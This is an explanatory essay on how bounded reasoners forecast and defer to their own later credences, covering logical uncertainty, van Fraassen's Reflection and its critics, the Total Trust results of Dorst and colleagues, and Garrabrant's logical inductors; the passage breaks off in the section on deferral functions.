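# How bounded reasoners forecast and trust their own future beliefs, including beliefs about human values

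## What does it mean to forecast one's own future beliefs?

A forecast of one's own future beliefs is a present estimate of how confident one will be in some claim at a stated later time. A doctor who orders a scan relies on such a forecast, because the scan is worth paying for only if it might change her mind. A mathematician relies on one when he decides to spend another month on a conjecture. An AI system that is unsure what people want needs one to choose between acting now, studying further and asking them. The subject draws on probability theory, theoretical computer science and epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge and rational belief).

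Most of the difficulty comes from limited computation. A bounded reasoner cannot work out everything its knowledge implies, so it can change its mind by thinking longer about what it already knows, as well as by observing something new. People and all computers are bounded reasoners. Standard probability theory explains well how observation should change beliefs, but it doesn't cover how further thinking should change them.

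The basic quantity is the credence, a degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. The statistician Good (1950) introduced the idea in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* by noting that he believed more intensely that it would rain tomorrow than that the roof above him would collapse. He treated a belief as depending on the claim, the believer's assumptions, and the believer's state of mind at that moment. Because the state of mind changes, the credence a person will hold next month (the later credence) is a separate quantity from today's, and the person can be uncertain about it now. Good also interpreted conditional belief, the belief in E given H, as one's present estimate of how strongly one would believe E if one knew H to be true.

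### Coins and digits of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two kinds of uncertainty with the example of a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output. This may be because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd and they haven't worked that out.

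Uncertainty about how the coin landed is empirical, and only observing the world can remove it. The digit is a case of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what already follows from what one knows, so more computation is enough to resolve it.

People often have sensible credences about matters of logical uncertainty, such as the digits of pi, even though nothing about them is random. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) considers the digit of pi in position 10^100, which nobody has the resources to compute, and gives each of the ten possible values a credence of about 1/10. Similarly, before any divisibility tests, a reasonable credence that a very large number N is prime is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Arithmetic alone can then give someone good reason to change that credence. If they test whether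 3 divides N, about one time in three it will, and the credence drops to zero. Otherwise the credence rises by half, to roughly 1 in 150.

Most practical questions mix the two kinds. Predicting whether a city's residents would approve of a new parking policy depends partly on facts that nobody has gathered yet and partly on conclusions that someone could draw by carefully reading all ten thousand comments already on file.

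### The present credence as an average of later ones

The main mathematical fact about forecasting one's own credence takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a reasoner is about to learn exactly one of several things, E₁ to Eₖ. Suppose also that it will respond by conditioning: its new credence in a claim H will be the credence it now gives H on the supposition of whatever it learns. The law of total probability, an elementary theorem, divides the present credence in H among these possibilities:

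P(H) = P(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + … + P(Eₖ) × P(H | Eₖ)

Each P(H | Eᵢ) is the credence the reasoner will hold if it learns Eᵢ. So the right-hand side is an average of the possible later credences, with the present chance of each as its weight. The present credence equals the present expectation of the later credence. Mathematicians call a quantity with this behaviour a martingale, and the equality is the martingale property. (It also follows from Reflection, a stronger principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about what to believe given each particular later credence.)

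Take a system that is 60% confident that people would approve of a policy. It expects further study to leave it at either 95% or 5%. Write x for the chance that it ends at 95%. Then

0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.60

which gives 0.90x = 0.55, so x is 0.55/0.90, or about 61%. The chance of ending at 5% is the other 39%.

The system's current credence of 60% and the two possible endpoints determine the odds between those endpoints. Suppose the system instead forecasts a nine-in-ten chance that the study will come out in favour. Its expected later credence would then be 86%, and if it really believed this, it should be at 86% already. If it stays at 60%, either it doesn't believe its own forecast or it thinks the study is biased.

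### Direction and certainty

Under the martingale property, a reasoner cannot expect its credence to rise or fall on average, but it can still forecast how certain it will become.

The system in the example thinks its credence is more likely to rise than fall, by 61% to 39%. But the rise would be 35 percentage points and the fall would be 55. Multiplied by its probability, each comes to about 21.4 points, so the two cancel. A coherent reasoner (one whose credences obey the laws of probability) can therefore think that its credence will probably go up, but it cannot expect a net change in either direction. If it could foresee a net change, it should make that change now.

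The same system can, however, predict how certain it will be. It knows today that after the study it will be 95% sure either that people would approve or that they wouldn't, but it doesn't know which.

We can measure the error of a credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A reasoner with credence p expects an error of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.0475 at either 95% or 5%. The system therefore expects the study to remove about four fifths of its error. This reduction of 0.1925 equals the variance of the later credence, as it does for every coherent forecast of this kind. Expecting to become much more certain therefore means expecting one's credence to move a long way, in a direction one can't know in advance.

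Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the general result for a broad class of error measures that includes this one. Learning something and conditioning on it never raises the reasoner's expected error, and it lowers expected error whenever the reasoner might end up with a different credence. This expectation is calculated from the reasoner's current credences, so a reasoner who starts with badly inaccurate credences can wrongly expect its accuracy to improve.

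One's current beliefs also limit the probability one can assign to becoming confident in a particular answer. Starting from 60% in favour of approval, the chance of ending at 95% or higher can't exceed 0.60/0.95, about 63%, however good the study is. The chance of ending at least 95% sure one way or the other has no such limit and can be 100%. A forecast like "we will be confident about this by spring" is therefore ambiguous. It may be reasonable if it means that the uncertainty will shrink, but if it means that we will be confident in the currently favoured answer, its probability can't exceed 63%.

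### Why the derivation fails for a bounded reasoner

All of this assumed coherence, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. One rule of coherence is that if A implies B, credence in A can't be higher than credence in B. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The only coherent credence is therefore 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The obvious credence for someone who hasn't computed the digit is 10%, which is incoherent.

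Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner is certain of every logical truth and aware of everything its knowledge implies. It could never change a credence by thinking, because thinking only reveals consequences of what it already knows, and its credences would already reflect them all. Yuan points out that a coherent reasoner can still learn a mathematical statement that its axioms leave open, such as the axioms' consistency. But a proof from axioms it already accepts can't change its credences.

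In the policy example, if "further study" means a fresh survey, the uncertainty is empirical and the derivation works as before, so long as the system is coherent. But suppose the study consists of working through the ten thousand comments on file. A coherent system would already have taken into account everything the comments imply. It would be certain that its later credence would equal its present one, so a forecast of "95% or 5%" would make no sense. A real system can sensibly make that forecast, and 61% and 39% look like the right odds. But the law of total probability is a theorem about coherent credences, and this system's credences aren't coherent, so the derivation doesn't show that its possible later credences must average out to its present one.

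The system's uncertainty about its future credence is also logical uncertainty. If the system knows its own program and has the comments in memory, the credence it will reach after reading them is the output of a known computation on a known input, just like the digit of pi. A coherent reasoner would give "I will end at 95%" a credence of 1 or 0, so only a bounded reasoner can be uncertain about its future credence in this way.

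Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to Good, whose 1950 book has a section on degrees of belief about mathematical theorems. Good noted that in theory one could work out by reasoning alone what each possible observation would support, before making any of them. In practice this takes too long, and people don't ask what an observation would tell them about a claim until they have made the observation. A full forecast of one's later credences requires those conditional credences in advance. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) opens with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

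A well-known argument makes it hard to drop coherence as a standard for limited reasoners. Someone with a 10% credence that the digit is a 7 should be willing to pay 99 cents for a bet that returns $10 if it is. If the digit isn't a 7, that bet loses money in every logically possible world. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and they usually treat vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality. But here the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the other person doesn't, and it seems harsh to call that person irrational. Pettigrew makes the same point with a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's Law, a formula that is always true but doesn't look it. Surely the student may start out uncertain and grow more confident with each row of the table.

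Pettigrew's solution, which builds on an idea of Hacking's, is to count the loss against a reasoner only if it occurs in every world the reasoner hasn't yet ruled out, including logically impossible ones. Someone who hasn't computed the digit hasn't ruled out a world in which it is a 7, so for them the bet isn't a guaranteed loss. On this view, thinking works like observing because both rule out worlds.

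With that change the martingale property comes back, at least for plans. Pettigrew's example is a reasoner about to draw up a truth table that will show whether two sentences, A and B, are both true. It holds these credences now and plans to move to one of two new sets:

| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| If the table shows that both are true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If the table shows that they are not both true | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

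The plan is acceptable because one pair of weights, 1/6 for the first outcome and 5/6 for the second, reproduces every number in the top row. For A, the weighted sum is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4. Pettigrew proves that a reasoner whose plan allows no such weights is vulnerable to a set of bets, some before and some after the learning, that together lose money in every world the reasoner hasn't ruled out.

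This is progress, but a bounded reasoner needs more. The result constrains a plan over a list of possible discoveries, and a person starting on a hard problem usually has no such list. Pettigrew also sets aside the question of how thinking rules out worlds. And the reasoner must still be certain of anything that is true in all the worlds it has left, which is a limited form of omniscience. Pettigrew replies that nobody can rule out every world where a claim is false without realising that they have done so. That seems doubtful, because someone might rule out half of those worlds on Monday and the other half on Tuesday, and never put the two results together.

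So a bounded reasoner can't derive its later credence from the laws of probability alone. Should it trust its later beliefs, given that thinking can go wrong? And can it predict them before doing the thinking that will produce them?

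## When should a reasoner defer to its later beliefs?

To defer to someone about a question is to let their opinion replace one's own. People defer to weather forecasters because forecasters have better information and know how to read it. One's own later self can look like an even safer choice, since it will know whatever turns up in the meantime and will have had longer to think. Van Fraassen turned this thought into a requirement of rationality in his 1984 article "Belief and the Will". Write π for a reasoner's present credences and P for its later credences, whatever those turn out to be. Reflection is the requirement that, for any claim A and any number r,

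π(A | P(A) = r) = r

Under Reflection, if you suppose that tomorrow you will be 90% confident that a bridge is safe, then on that supposition you should be 90% confident now. The beliefs of anyone who obeys Reflection also have the martingale property.

### The betting argument

Van Fraassen argued that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who violates Reflection, whatever happens. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the bets. Suppose, for example, that Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that by next week she will be 90% confident of some claim. She doesn't fully trust that future confidence, so today she is only 70% confident of the claim on the supposition that she reaches it. She accepts any bet she considers fair.

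1. Today, Ann sells the bookmaker a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if the claim is true. They agree to cancel the sale unless her credence next week is 90%. She is 70% confident on that supposition, so the price is fair to her.
2. Also today, Ann takes a side bet on her own later credence. She wins $12 if it is 90% and loses $8 otherwise. Her expected gain is 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 8, which is zero, so this is fair too.
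3. Next week, if her credence is 90%, the bookmaker offers her a $100 ticket on the claim for $90. By then she thinks that is a fair price, and she buys it.

| | Credence reaches 90%, claim true | Credence reaches 90%, claim false | Credence doesn't reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$30 | +$70 | 0 |
| Side bet | +$12 | +$12 | −$8 |
| Last bet | +$10 | −$90 | 0 |
| Total | −$8 | −$8 | −$8 |

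Ann sells a ticket for $70 and buys it back for $90, so she loses $20 on those two bets whenever her credence reaches 90%. With the side bet, she loses the same amount in every outcome. If she departed from Reflection in the other direction, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of each bet and profit in the same way.

### Later selves that don't deserve trust

But some later selves are obviously bad guides. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain they will take LSQ tonight is certain that they will have this confidence, so under Reflection they should already be 99% confident that they can fly.

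William Talbott (1991) made a similar point about forgetting. In his example, you are eating spaghetti, which you have for dinner one night in ten, and you know that you will later forget this meal. Your later credence that you had spaghetti tonight will be 10%. If you followed Reflection, you would lower your credence to 10% now, even though the plate is in front of you.

A case from Patrick Maher (1992) is less clear-cut. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If you learn beforehand that you will become certain of heads, your confidence in heads should rise from 50% to 95%, but not to certainty. There is a 90% chance that Persi knows how the coin landed and a 5% chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly.

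So the betting argument, or at least the conclusion that Ann is irrational, must be wrong. Christensen's explanation is that a person's beliefs at different times don't have to fit together, any more than the beliefs of two different people do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences over time if their earlier and later beliefs fit together no better than those of strangers.

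Michael Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) traces the problem to assumptions of infallibility. If Ann can be wrong about her own credences, her loss is no longer certain. She might buy the $90 ticket next week in the mistaken belief that she is 90% confident. The first sale would then be void and she would lose $8 on the side bet, but she would make $10 on the last ticket if the claim were true. Rescorla proves that, without these assumptions, someone who violates Reflection but updates by conditioning avoids a sure loss, while anyone who updates in another way is still exposed to one.

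Van Fraassen (1995) replied, without using the betting argument, to critics whose examples mostly resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would ruin his judgment. He returned to the subject in *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), a comment on Rescorla's weaker assumptions about sure loss and self-knowledge.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs instead keeps the bets but changes what we should conclude from them. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, since there is no possible world in which both beliefs are true. But someone who believes *that they believe* both A and not-A might be right about that, and might even have good evidence for it. Briggs calls this self-doubt. A self-doubting person must be wrong either about A or about their own mind, but their beliefs are still consistent.

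On this view, the bets against Ann show only that she doubts herself, whereas the bets against someone who doesn't update by conditioning show that their beliefs are incoherent. This seems right to me in the drug case, because matching one's present credence to the drugged one would stop the bookmaker but would require believing that one can fly.

 

Briggs then works out when Reflection does hold. It follows from the probability axioms, given some idealisations, if the reasoner is certain of two things: that it will update by conditioning, and that whatever it takes as evidence will be true. Few reasoners can be certain of either, so Briggs adds a version with a correction term, Distorted Reflection:

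π(A | P(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the reasoner expects a later credence of r to overshoot what its evidence will then support. For each body of evidence that might accompany a later credence of r, the reasoner subtracts its present credence in A given that evidence from r. D is the average of these differences, weighted by their probability. In Persi's case, the later credence is 100% and his report supports only 95%, so D is 5 percentage points and the formula gives 95%. With LSQ, no evidence the person expects could support a credence of 99%. D is then the whole gap between 99% and the present credence, and learning about the future confidence doesn't change the present credence.

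Expecting to doubt a belief later is sometimes a reason to doubt it now. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a major discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she expects to receive evidence that is accurate and not misleading, and to respond to it properly, then on the supposition that she will come to doubt her discovery, she should doubt it now.

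Distorted Reflection doesn't determine how much a reasoner should trust itself, because, as Briggs acknowledges, it is a consequence of the probability calculus. Like Bayes's theorem, it breaks a hard quantity into parts that are usually easier to estimate, but they may not be easier for a bounded reasoner. To calculate D, the reasoner must know its present credence in A given each body of evidence it might receive, and Good said people don't work out these conditional credences in advance.

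### Allowing for lost information

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two reasons for distrusting an adviser. She may have poor judgment, or she may lack information that you have. If she lacks only the information, her opinion is still useful. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. You should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopting her 5% or ignoring her.

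Elga applies the same rule to one's later self. If ρ is a set of credences you might have later, and X is everything you know now that you will have forgotten by then, the rule is

π(H | P = ρ) = ρ(H | X)

Your later self will doubt that you had spaghetti tonight because it will have forgotten the meal. But if it supposed that you had the vivid experience you are having now, it would be almost certain that you ate spaghetti, so you should be almost certain too. A principle that only made an exception for forgetting would not tell you how confident to be in this case.

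Deferring to later beliefs also requires a separate correction for losing track of time. Suppose you are waiting for a train that you think has a 50% chance of coming, and you know that if it comes, it will come in exactly one hour. You have no watch. After 55 minutes you will suspect that the hour has passed, and your credence that the train is coming will have dropped to perhaps 40%. Foreseeing that drop is no reason to lower your credence now. The opinion to defer to is the one your later self would have if it knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

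Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely justified, even with these corrections. If a trusted forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, it would be sensible to conclude that she had gone mad. If you learned that you would come to believe it yourself, it would be sensible to conclude that you would have gone mad too.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection also fails when the later self is "modest", even without drugs or forgetting. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses "expert" for anything worth deferring to, including a person, a body of evidence or a later self. A modest expert isn't certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to. For a later self, this means not being certain what its own credences are. This is natural for a bounded reasoner, whose credences come from computations it may not have checked.

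Their simplest example has two possible worlds, a and b, and ambiguous evidence. If a is the actual world, the expert's credence in a is 0.7. If b is the actual world, the expert's credence in a is 0.4. Now suppose that the expert's credence in a is 0.7. This happens only in world a, so on that supposition you must be certain of a:

π(a | P(a) = 0.7) = 1

Reflection requires the answer to be 0.7. No coherent credences can satisfy both unless they initially assign world a zero probability. The same contradiction arises with every modest expert, because supposing what the expert thinks gives you information the expert doesn't have.

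Several philosophers have therefore replaced Reflection with New Reflection:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ)

The dot stands for any claim. Your credences on the supposition that the expert's credences are ρ should match the credences the expert would have after learning that its credences are ρ. In the example, an expert who learned that its credence in a was 0.7 would also become certain of a, so the conflict disappears. *Deference Done Right* compares three principles of deference across several kinds of expert, including one's own future credences, and finds only one of the principles tenable.

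But New Reflection is too weak. Dorst and colleagues change the numbers so that the expert's credence in a is 0.2 if a is the actual world and 0.8 if b is. This expert always favours the wrong world. Someone who is 50% confident of each world can still satisfy New Reflection towards it, because an expert who learned that its credence in a was 0.2 would become certain of a, just as you would. New Reflection constrains only what you think of the opinions the expert would have after learning its own credences, so it allows you to think that the expert's actual opinions are worthless.

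This anti-expert also satisfies the martingale property, since its expected credence in a is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as yours. The self-doubting expert's expected credence is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, which differs from yours, although that expert is closer to the truth than you are in both worlds. So a match between your present credence and the average of your later ones isn't enough to show that the later ones deserve trust, and a modest later self may deserve trust despite a mismatch.

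### Letting the expert decide

A bet shows why the anti-expert is useless. You win $1 for picking the actual world and lose $1 for picking the other. If you let the anti-expert choose, it picks the wrong world and you are certain to lose $1. If you choose yourself, you break even on average. Dorst and colleagues propose this comparison as the general test of deference. You defer to an expert if, for every possible decision, you would be at least as happy to have it made using the expert's credences as using your own, with your preferences applied in both cases.

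The link between belief and decision goes back to a theorem that Good published in 1967. It shows that looking at free evidence before making a choice never lowers the expected result, so long as you update by conditioning. Whatever the evidence shows, you will pick the option that is best given that finding, so the option you would have picked without looking can't be better. Since this is true for every possible finding, it is also true on average.

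Brian Skyrms (1990) and Simon Huttegger (2014) connected this result to Reflection. If you obey Reflection towards your later self, you will prefer to decide with its credences. The converse also holds if the later self is certain of its own credences, so if you would let such a self make every decision, you must obey Reflection towards it. The converse fails for a modest later self. For example, you can reasonably let the expert with credences 0.7 and 0.4 decide, even though you can't obey Reflection towards it.

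To find what deference to a modest expert requires, Dorst and colleagues start from a condition they call Simple Trust. For any claim q and any threshold t,

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

If you learn that the expert is at least 70% confident of a claim, you should be at least 70% confident of it too. Learning that the expert is exactly 70% confident might count against the claim if you had expected a higher figure, but learning that the expert is at least 70% confident should only count in its favour.

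Simple Trust still isn't enough to justify letting the expert make every decision. In the following example, there are three possible worlds, and you satisfy Simple Trust towards the expert on every claim about them.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's credences in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's credences in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
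| Expert's credences in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a bet | +29 | −3 | −13 |

By your credences the bet is worth −0.26, so you would rather refuse it. By the expert's credences it is worth 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the world, so the expert will accept it whatever happens. The example also refutes a conjecture by Dorst, one of the paper's writers. Dorst had argued in *Evidence* that a version of Simple Trust extended to conditional credences was necessary and sufficient for always preferring to use free evidence. That version holds in this example too.

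The remedy is to apply the principle to estimates of any quantity, such as the payoff of a bet or the number of inches of rain next week. Write E_π(X) for your estimate of a quantity X and E(X) for the expert's. Total Trust is the condition that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

The three-world example violates this. You are certain that the expert's estimate of the bet is at least 0.3, and yours is −0.26.

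Dorst and colleagues prove that you have Total Trust in an expert exactly when you would let it make every decision. One half of the proof shows that if Total Trust fails, there is some decision you would not let the expert make. Suppose you value a gamble at only $60 given that the expert values it at $70 or more, and the expert must choose for you between the gamble and a sure payment of just under $70. It will take the gamble exactly when it values it at $70 or more, and in those cases you would rather have the payment. In every other case it takes the payment, so you would do better to take the payment yourself than to let the expert choose.

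In the betting argument, Ann's bookmaker offered the last bet only if her credence came out at 90%. Dorst and colleagues instead consider a bookmaker who must fix both sets of options in advance, regardless of the later credences, and always include the option not to bet. This bookmaker can guarantee a profit exactly when Total Trust fails. So a reasoner with a modest later self must violate Reflection, but can do so without exposing itself to this kind of loss. Dorst and colleagues suspect that losses that depend on varying the options don't show irrationality, but they say the issue needs more discussion.

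### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be closer to the truth than yours by every reasonable measure of error. A measure is reasonable here if every coherent reasoner expects its own estimate to do better by that measure than any other particular number.

The word "every" is essential because a lower expected error on one measure, such as the squared distance from the truth used earlier, doesn't guarantee even Simple Trust. Dorst and colleagues show this with an example they owe to Pettigrew. You are 20% confident of a claim, and you know that an expert will be certain of it if it is true and 40% confident if it is false. Your expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while the expert's is only 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128. But if someone offers a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the claim is true, the expert will buy it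 in either case, even though by your credences it is worth only $20. A reasoner can therefore expect its squared error to fall and still have good reason not to leave its decisions to its later self.

You can also test directly whether an expert deserves Total Trust. Each set of opinions the expert might have comes with an "undoubting view", which is what the expert would think if it held those opinions and learned that it did. Each set must be an average of its own undoubting view and the other sets of opinions that the expert, if it held that set, would think it might have. Your credences must be an average of all the possible sets.

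The expert with credences 0.7 and 0.4 passes the test. In world a, its undoubting view is certainty that a is true, and 0.7 is halfway between 1 and 0.4. In world b, its undoubting view is certainty that a is false, and 0.4 is a weighted average of 0 and 0.7. Anyone whose credence in a lies between 0.4 and 0.7 can therefore have Total Trust in this expert. The anti-expert fails because its credence in world a is 0.2, and passing would require a credence between 0.8 and 1. A later self can pass even if it seriously doubts its own reasoning, provided that those doubts move its credences towards, but not beyond, the other opinions it considers possible.

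### Trust on a single question

The discussion so far concerns deference on every question, which is rare. People defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Dorst and colleagues also give the example of one's later self, which people trust to know how full next month's schedule will be but not to settle how hard to work today.

Total Trust and Reflection are not equivalent when deference covers only one question, even if the expert has no self-doubt. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, a forecaster is always either certain of rain, certain of no rain, or 60% confident of rain. You give each of the two certain forecasts a probability of one quarter and believe they are always right. When she is 60% confident, you think it rains only half the time, so you consider her overconfident in those cases.

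You don't obey Reflection about rain, because given a forecast of 60% your credence is 50%. You do have Total Trust in her about rain. Given a forecast of 60% or more, your credence is two thirds, and given a forecast of 60% or less, it is one third. Suppose now that a $100 ticket on rain costs $55:

- If you decide without hearing the forecast, you are 50% confident and don't buy, so you gain nothing.
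- If the forecaster decides for you, she buys whenever she is at 60% or 100%. Your expected gain is 0.25 × $45 − 0.5 × $5, or $8.75.
- If you hear the forecast and then decide for yourself, you buy only when she is certain. Your expected gain is 0.25 × $45, or $11.25.

So an overconfident adviser can be well worth using, though it is better still to correct the advice. A reasoner may be unable to correct its later self's credence, because its earlier self no longer exists by the time that credence is formed. The correction is still possible if the earlier self left a record of how much to discount the credence.

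This doesn't contradict the result of Skyrms and Huttegger, which covers decisions of every kind, including bets that depend on the forecast as well as on the rain. For example, the forecaster would buy a $55 ticket on rain that is valid only on days when the forecast is 60%, but you would expect to lose money on it. The equivalence between Total Trust and expected accuracy holds for single quantities. Dorst and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence with letting the expert decide also holds question by question, but they had proved only that willingness to let the expert decide implies Total Trust.

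The accuracy result in Dorst and colleagues scores one estimate at a time, while *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) looks for measures that score a whole set of opinions at once. Both papers assume that the reasoner and every possible version of the expert are coherent. A bounded reasoner is incoherent both now and later, so these theorems describe what justified trust in a later self would look like but don't show that a bounded reasoner could have it. Showing that would require constructing a reasoner with limited computation and proving that it trusts its own later credences.

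## How does a logical inductor come to trust its later beliefs?

Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a reasoner of this kind in 2016 and called it a logical inductor. Each day it produces a new set of credences about sentences in a formal language. The sentences can be mathematical conjectures or claims about what a computer program will output, including the program that computes the credences. A logical inductor has to satisfy only one condition, which is roughly that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from it while risking a limited amount. Its trust in its later credences follows from this condition and doesn't have to be built in separately.

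### Credences as prices

The condition treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor's credence in the sentence is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share. If its credence in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is 0.98 today, a share costs 98 cents.

A slow but reliable process lists theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The inductor can use this list, and its challenge is to assign sensible credences to sentences that are not yet on it.

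A trader is a program that reads the day's prices and all earlier prices and places orders. One simple trader compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the other. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

A trader exploits the inductor if the possible values of its holdings have a lower limit but no upper limit over time. These are the values in every world that the theorems so far haven't ruled out, where a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader could lose everything it has spent. Afterwards every share is worth $1, so the trader's total gain grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

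A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" appears on the list, at least one set of shares pays out in every remaining world, so the holdings are worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the approach as similar in spirit to Hacking's, and it also uses worlds that the reasoner hasn't ruled out yet. But it is less strict than Pettigrew's version, which requires certainty about anything true in all the remaining worlds. A logical inductor's prices can fall short of certainty about such a fact for a while, as long as this doesn't give an efficient trader unlimited profit.

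### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because the right prices depend on what the traders do, which depends on the prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A share in it pays $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so a trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit whatever the price was.

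Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 45 cents and sells at 55 cents must then have some price in between at which it does neither. In effect, traders have access to prices with only limited precision.

To set prices against a single trader, the algorithm uses a rule that adds the number of shares the trader would buy to the current price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader places no orders, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and it can't profit from either. The algorithm searches for a close approximation to these prices, at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its gains over all days add up to at most $1.

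The algorithm combines the efficient traders into a single trader, including more of them from a list each day. It caps each trader's possible losses and adds their orders together, giving smaller weights to traders further down the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so the algorithm only needs to set prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

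This proves that a logical inductor exists for any list of theorems that a program can produce. The results below hold for every logical inductor, whether or not this algorithm produced it. In a shorter account of the same work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

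### Getting ahead of the proofs

The theorems about logical inductors mostly concern sequences of sentences, one for each day. A sequence is efficiently computable if a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Finding out whether that sentence is true may still be very hard.

For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms don't prove this in general. Let the nth sentence be that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when given the input n. This sentence is easy to write, but checking it means running the program, which might take far more than n days. The inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1. If that credence were below 90% for infinitely many n, a trader could repeatedly buy an underpriced share, wait for the program to finish and collect the dollar the share pays.

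Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

The proofs of self-trust rely mainly on a related result, Preemptive Learning. Suppose that, for every large n, the price of the nth sentence will reach at least 70 cents on or after day n. Then its price on day n is already at least 70 cents, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares early and selling them when they reached 70 cents. The result also holds for bundles of shares, including those in which the trader holds some shares and owes others.

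### Estimating quantities, including its own credences

To forecast its later credences, an inductor needs estimates of numbers as well as credences in sentences. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, even if nobody knows which. One example is the number that is 1 if there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict these variables to values from 0 to 1 for convenience. They define the inductor's expectation of X on day n as

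Eₙ(X) = [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)] / n

where Pₙ gives its credences on that day. Suppose that on day 4 the credences that X exceeds 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The expectation is 2.4/4, or 0.6. This is also the price of a bundle containing a quarter of a share in each of the four sentences, so traders can trade expectations too.

The inductor's own credences are also logically uncertain variables. A program computes them, so a formula can refer to "the credence in φ on day 1,000" before the program has run that far.

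By Theorem 4.11.1, on introspection, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain of roughly what its current credences are, though not necessarily of their exact values. For example, given a sequence of sentences φₙ, the inductor can assess on each day n whether its credence in φₙ that day lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If the credence is more than a small margin from both endpoints, the inductor is nearly certain of the correct answer. The margin and the remaining doubt both shrink to zero as n grows, but there is no guarantee for credences within the margin.

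### No expected change

A deferral function f specifies which later beliefs the inductor is forecasting. It maps each day n to a later day m = f(n), such as day n + 1, day 2n or day 2ⁿ. A program must be able to compute m from n in time polynomial in m, so that a trader can recognise day m when it comes.

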